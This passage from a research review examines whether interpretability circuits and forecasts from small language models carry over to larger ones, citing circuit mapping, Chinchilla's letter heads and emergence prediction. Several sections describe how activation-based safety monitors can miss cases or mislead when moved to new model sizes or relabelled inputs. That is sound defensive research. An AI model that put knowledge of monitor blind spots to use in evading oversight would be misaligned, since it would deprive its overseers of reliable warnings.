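Longer training could help distinguish these explanations, as could tests that do not depend on the final answer. If researchers know the circuit from a larger model, they can look for its parts in the smaller one, as Nanda and colleagues did with the five frequencies. They can also train the small model to imitate the large one. If it then performs the task, as Singh and colleagues' networks did, and patching shows that it uses the same steps, the small model already had enough capacity for the circuit. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a run that has not generalised after 400,000 steps might still do so later.

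## What a critical scale would mean for interpretability

If larger models use the same algorithms as small ones, only with more components, studying a small model is an easier way to learn how a large one works. If some circuits appear only above a critical scale, nobody can study them until someone trains a model of that size. Researchers would plan their work differently in each case, although some of the usual conclusions don't follow as strictly as they seem to.

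### If larger models only add components

Even when change is only quantitative, researchers must find which of the larger model's components carry out the algorithm, and that search grows quickly with model size. By the counting method Makou and colleagues used, the 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 1,324 connections between components, while Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model with 80 layers of 64 heads, has about 13.4 million.

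Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tested whether a small model's circuit can show where to look in a larger one. They scored how much each attention head and MLP in the small model mattered to a task, then learned a mapping from those scores to the larger model's components:

m = σ(s · W), and new activation = m · (normal activation) + (1 − m) · (corrupted activation).

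Here s is the list of scores, W is the mapping, and σ squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1. The researchers adjusted W until the larger model's output stayed close to normal, with a penalty for keeping too many components. To test a mapping, they kept a growing share of the components it ranked highest and averaged the recovered performance across the shares. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions, where a random mapping scored 0.25 to 0.28. The last column compares the two circuits after subtracting that random score from each one's score.

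| Small to larger model | Mapped circuit | Circuit found directly in the larger model | Share recovered | Share recovered beyond a random mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 to 3 billion | 0.48 | 0.47 | 103% | 105% |
| Llama 3, 1 to 8 billion | 0.51 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| Llama 3, 3 to 8 billion | 0.46 | 1.02 | 45% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 1.5 billion | 0.30 | 1.07 | 28% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 to 3 billion | 0.37 | 1.13 | 33% | 14% |
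| Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 3 billion | 0.33 | 1.13 | 29% | 6% |

In Llama 3, the mapped circuit scored about the same at 3 and 8 billion parameters. The share recovered fell because the direct search did twice as well in the larger model, so the fall doesn't show that the small circuit became a worse guide. The small circuit carried information, since shuffling its scores cut the result at 3 billion parameters from 0.48 to 0.27. In Qwen2.5, the mapped circuits were barely better than random ones, even between models that differ only two- or threefold in size. But a poor mapping is weak evidence of a new algorithm, because the method treats each head and MLP as a unit and could fail if several heads in the larger model shared a role that one head has in the smaller model.

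We can learn little from a small model about how well a large one will perform, even if both use the same algorithm. GPT-3's jump in accuracy on three-digit addition may have happened without a change of method, so someone who fully understood how a smaller model adds could still have been surprised by how well the largest one did.

### If some circuits appear only above a critical scale

Even if there is a critical scale, failing to find a circuit in a small model can be evidence that a larger model lacks it. As an invented example, suppose researchers list 100 possible circuits. The small model has 40 of them, and the large model has 38 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60. A circuit picked at random from the list then has a 44% chance of being in the large model, while one that the small model lacks has a 10% chance. Even a 10% chance may be too high a risk if the circuit supports a dangerous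 ability.

The estimate would improve if new circuits left traces below the threshold. Hanna and Ameisen found such traces, in the form of nascent planning features, in mid-sized Qwen3 models. But they knew which features to look for because they already had a larger model that succeeded. Someone with only the smaller models would have had little reason to single those features out.

Monitors, which are programs that read a model's activations while it runs and flag signs of unwanted behaviour, are a harder problem. Suppose engineers want a warning whenever the examples in a prompt teach the model a new task, and they build the monitor on the induction heads of a small model. Larger models also have induction heads, so the same design would keep producing plausible readings, but it would miss cases because function vector heads would carry most of the information about the task.

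Engineers can't move a monitor to a new model unchanged, because the two models' vectors have different lengths and meanings. They have to refit it, and they may notice the problem when they test it on cases with known answers. But the usual tests can mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that mattered when a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had no effect. The result also held for new questions. Yet swapping in the neurons' values from other questions changed almost nothing, because those values hardly varied. A monitor built on these neurons would give nearly the same reading whichever capital the question was about.

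No published study seems to have followed one monitor through a series of model sizes, so nobody knows how often such failures would occur.

If mechanisms can change at any size, researchers may have to examine each new generation of models afresh, though they could save effort by tracing only what is new. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) does this for a base model and a version of it trained to reason, using circuit graphs that contain only the difference between them. It found that the features that make the reasoning model write "Wait" relied mainly on representations the base model already had. But a reasoning model inherits its layers from its base model, whereas the layers of a 70-billion-parameter model have no such correspondence with those of a 7-billion-parameter one. The Qwen2.5 results of Shao and colleagues show how hard it can be to construct one.

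A change with scale could also make circuits easier to find. The reported shift in Qwen2.5 concentrated factual recall in a single layer, which made it easy to spot. In Llama 3, the direct search for a multiple-choice circuit worked better at 8 billion parameters than at 3 billion. Yavuz offers one possible reason, having searched models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for groups of neurons that could change the answer to a two-step question. In 13 of the 15 cases where the model was less sure of its answer, two groups with no neuron in common could each change it, compared with 4 of the 13 cases where it was surer. If larger models are surer of their answers, they may contain fewer alternative routes for researchers to trace.

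That is speculative, since Yavuz chose the cut-off between "sure" and "less sure" after seeing some of the results and did not compare sizes. It also conflicts with the results on copying circuits in Pythia, where repeated searches gave less consistent results in larger models. The bottleneck in Qwen2.5 is easy to find but may reveal little about the algorithm.

### Tracing a circuit at 70 billion parameters

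Even if circuits change in kind as models grow, the methods for finding them might still work. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried these methods on Chinchilla, using questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to accounting. A model can favor the right answer text and still fail such a question by choosing the wrong letter. The researchers therefore scored three sizes of Chinchilla on both the letter and the answer text the model preferred. Random guessing would score 25%.

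| Parameters | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter model had learned some of the answers but could not give the matching letters. On a second test, which required only finding the option that matched a given word fragment, just the 70-billion-parameter model beat chance. The smaller models spread their predictions evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to answer with one of those letters but not how to choose the right one.

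To find the components that directly produce the answer letter, Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each head and MLP in the largest model adds directly to the logits of the four letters. They subtracted the average over the four, because a component that raises all of them equally doesn't help the model choose between them. If a head adds 2.0 to B and 0.4 to each of the others, the average is 0.8 and its net effect on B is 1.2. Of the model's 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive effects. When the researchers replaced the activations of these components with those from a different question, the model mostly gave that question's answer.

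The methods therefore worked on a model hundreds of times larger than GPT-2 small. But patching the two components with the largest direct effects changed the answer much less than those effects suggested, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation.

The most informative components were the "correct letter" heads. Suppose the right answer is C. Earlier heads, called content gatherers, attend to the text of option C and send the last token information about which option it is. The correct letter heads then match this information against the four labels, attend to "C" and raise its logit. Each label comes before its option's text, and attention only reaches backwards, so the vector at "C" can't contain information about that text. By this stage the model has probably determined the answer and only has to output its letter, although a later label could still carry information about earlier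 options.

The researchers then asked what information these heads use. Each head compares a query from the last token with a key at each label, and the researchers could compress both to three dimensions without harming performance on ordinary questions. One would expect this if the heads only need to tell four labels apart, because four points around their common average span at most three dimensions. The researchers guessed that these dimensions stood for a position in a list, such as "third item", which should work for any set of labels.

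This was only partly right. When they changed the punctuation or removed the introductory sentence, the compressed heads worked as before. When they replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did poorly and the correct letter heads hardly contributed.

The vectors for random letters pointed in roughly the same directions as those for A to D but were shorter, so the heads seem to use a general feature for position in a list, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. Length matters because attention depends on the product of query and key. Suppose the right label normally scores 4 points higher than each of the other three before softmax, which gives it 95% of the attention. If query and key are both half as long, the lead shrinks to 1 point and the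 share to 48%. A monitor that read the three dimensions to tell which option Chinchilla had chosen would therefore become less reliable when someone relabelled the options, even if the model stayed the same size.

### The same skill in much smaller models

Chinchilla has a circuit for answering multiple-choice questions at 70 billion parameters but lacks the ability at 7 billion. This looks like a good example of a critical scale, but Lieberum and colleagues doubted that size was the reason. They thought the skill probably appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because it is hard for a network to learn.

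Later work supports them. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) studied multiple-choice answering in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Olmo with 7 billion and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion. They used MMLU, a separate test of choosing plausible sentence endings, and a simple task whose prompt states the answer ("Corn is yellow. What color is corn?"), so the model only has to find the matching letter. All three models did well above chance on all three tasks, even though the Qwen model is less than a quarter the size of the Chinchilla model that could not name letters at all.

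What they found partly resembles Chinchilla's circuit. Attention heads were mostly responsible for choosing a letter, and only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer of Olmo had a noticeable effect. A single head in layer 24 carried the information about which option was right. They did not look for content gatherers or compress the heads, so the comparison can't show that the steps are the same.

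The labels caused a different problem in Olmo and Qwen2.5. When the answer labels were random letters, both models first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, and switched to the right letters only in late layers. If Chinchilla does something similar, that might explain some of the loss that the compressed heads did not recover, but nobody has tested this.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also followed Olmo through training and found that its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 steps. A snapshot from before step 80,000 would have looked like a model too small for the task. Researchers would have learned almost nothing about how a large model names letters from the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but a well-chosen model a fifth of its size would have been useful.

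### How far circuit studies reach now

Few researchers have traced circuits in models as large as Chinchilla since then. According to Shao and colleagues, most such work still uses models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer. One obstacle is a lack of tools for larger models. Hanna and Ameisen could test only the behaviour of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, because open transcoders for Qwen3 were then available only for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

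Companies can go further with their own models. Anthropic developed the method in *Circuit Tracing* on an 18-layer language model before applying it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's later work on rhymes in Claude Opus 4.6 did not trace a circuit from input to output.

Yavuz describes an example that Goodfire, an interpretability company, published on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. The model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, it answered "Simba", an intermediate step in the reasoning. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 91%. This shows that the group matters, but other groups might matter too. Yavuz copied the design in smaller models by patching every subset of 12 neurons (4,096 in all) with their activations from the question "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?"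 Four neurons were enough to change the answer in one model, and seven or eight in the other two.

Two models can therefore use different neurons, or different heads, and still run the same algorithm. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) measured how much circuits vary within one model by searching for them on several variants of the same task. On average, 30–66% of the connections found in either of two variants' circuits were in both. In one test on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, a circuit found with one variant kept 39% of the model's performance on a second variant, while the circuit found with the second variant kept 93%.

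### Predicting an ability before it appears

Researchers would worry less about critical scales if they could predict them. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, did so for behaviour, using models that were still at chance. Their method starts from the observation that fine-tuning a model on a task, which means training it further on examples of that task, makes the ability appear in weaker models. More examples shift it further. They describe accuracy with

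accuracy = A · max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the model's pre-training loss, B is the accuracy at chance, and A is how fast accuracy climbs once the loss falls below E, the point of emergence. E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C.

After fitting k, α and C to many fine-tuned models, the researchers set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should gain the ability without fine-tuning.

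They fitted it to snapshots of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, then checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point. They also left out the later snapshots to measure how early, in training compute, they could have made each prediction.

| Benchmark | What it tests | How far ahead the prediction worked |
|---|---|---|
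| MMLU | Knowledge of many subjects | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

This is real forecasting, but over a short distance. Chinchilla's 70-billion-parameter model takes about ten times as much compute to train as the 7-billion one, even on the same text. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance at 1,000 times the compute, though only for abilities that were already improving. Snell and colleagues also applied their method to APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would emerge at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because no Llama 2 model is that large.

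Models of 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters performed about equally well when they had the same loss, before and after fine-tuning. This fits the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. The threshold also changed with the training text, since a second series of OpenLLaMA models, trained on a different collection, acquired two of the abilities earlier.

The study leaves open why fine-tuning works. It might speed up an internal change that has not yet begun, or bring out an ability that the model already has. If the second explanation is right, small models often contain precursors of what larger ones do, and researchers could look for them by comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning. Predicting abilities with fine-tuning requires a benchmark and training examples, so it won't work for abilities that nobody has thought to test.

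### Warnings from inside the model

Researchers could in principle use internal signals to predict such an ability before it appears. The recall circuits that Zucchet and colleagues studied and the syntactic attention in BERT both formed before the abilities they support. But according to Barez and colleagues, nearly all such evidence is retrospective. Researchers needed the finished model to know what to measure, as they did with the progress measures for grokking.

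Some measures avoid this difficulty because they don't refer to a particular mechanism. The local learning coefficient describes, roughly, how freely a network's weights can move without raising the loss. Its value changes at times that match known events in training. Researchers applied one variant to single heads in a small transformer and found a previously undocumented circuit that memorises common groups of tokens. But Barez and colleagues found no case in which researchers had used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. The variant for single heads also takes a lot of compute, and researchers have shown it working only in toy models.

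Forecasts of memorisation come closer to real prediction. Barez and colleagues describe work by Biderman and colleagues (2023), who used smaller models and partly trained ones to predict which texts a full-sized model would memorise. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid misses, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run, while a miss means paying for a full model that leaks the text. By the same reasoning, a developer forecasting a dangerous ability should accept many false alarms from a small model to avoid missing one real threshold.

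### Differences between training runs

A forecast from one small model also depends on random variation in its training. To measure this effect, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained the *PolyPythias*, a set of Pythia models at five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds per size that varied both the starting weights and the order of the data.

Most of the results are reassuring. Models of every size began to answer better than chance at about step 1,000, around the time that induction heads form in Pythia. The researchers also trained probes to detect seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, in the models' activations. This information developed similarly in all five sizes, and they concluded that trends in the smaller models reliably predict those in the larger ones.

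The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters. Their loss spiked during training, and their final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for that size. A researcher who trained a single model at 410 million parameters might therefore get an unusual one about a fifth of the time, though ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely. Runs with similar accuracy also disagreed about individual questions. On a scale where 0 means agreement at chance and 1 means identical answers, two runs of the same size with different seeds scored about 0.5.

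The study covers a roughly thirtyfold range of model sizes, all smaller than those at which researchers have reported changes in planning or factual recall. The probes also show what information a model contains, but not which circuit uses it. Repeating the experiment at 70 billion parameters would be far too expensive for most laboratories. Barez and colleagues describe a cheaper option, the forked run, in which researchers continue training from one saved snapshot several times with different data orders. Forked runs show which later developments depend on chance, but not how much the starting weights matter.

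### Preparing for the next size

Researchers who want to use small models as evidence should compare several sizes from one family, trained on the same text. Chinchilla and Qwen2.5 would have given opposite impressions of whether a model with a few billion parameters can name letters, and only a comparison within a family separates the effect of size from that of training. Researchers should also save snapshots during training, because Olmo's skill appeared within 20,000 steps. At each size, they need to measure how much the circuits found in one model vary between searches and between wordings of the task, because only differences larger than this variation can be evidence that size matters.

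Researchers should also write down predictions before anyone trains the next model. For behaviour, the method of Snell and colleagues already gives a number to check. For circuits, a prediction could specify which types of head the larger model will have and how much accuracy it will lose without them. Once the larger model exists, but before anyone has traced it, a mapping like the one Shao and colleagues learned could name the specific components. Failed predictions would be especially useful because they would show where knowledge from small models stops applying. These predictions would also provide the first forward-looking evidence on internal early warnings, which are almost entirely untested.

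Developers would have to recheck monitors at every size, and again after further training. Barez and colleagues propose a cycle for use during training, in which developers monitor a quantity, decide in advance what range is acceptable, intervene if it leaves that range, and then test the model again. No published system carries out the whole cycle at scale. If a monitor reads a circuit, developers could track how much of the behaviour disappears when they patch that circuit with activations from other prompts. If patching removes 80% of the behaviour in one model and 40% in a larger one, the larger model is probably using another route as well, even if the monitor still passes its old tests.
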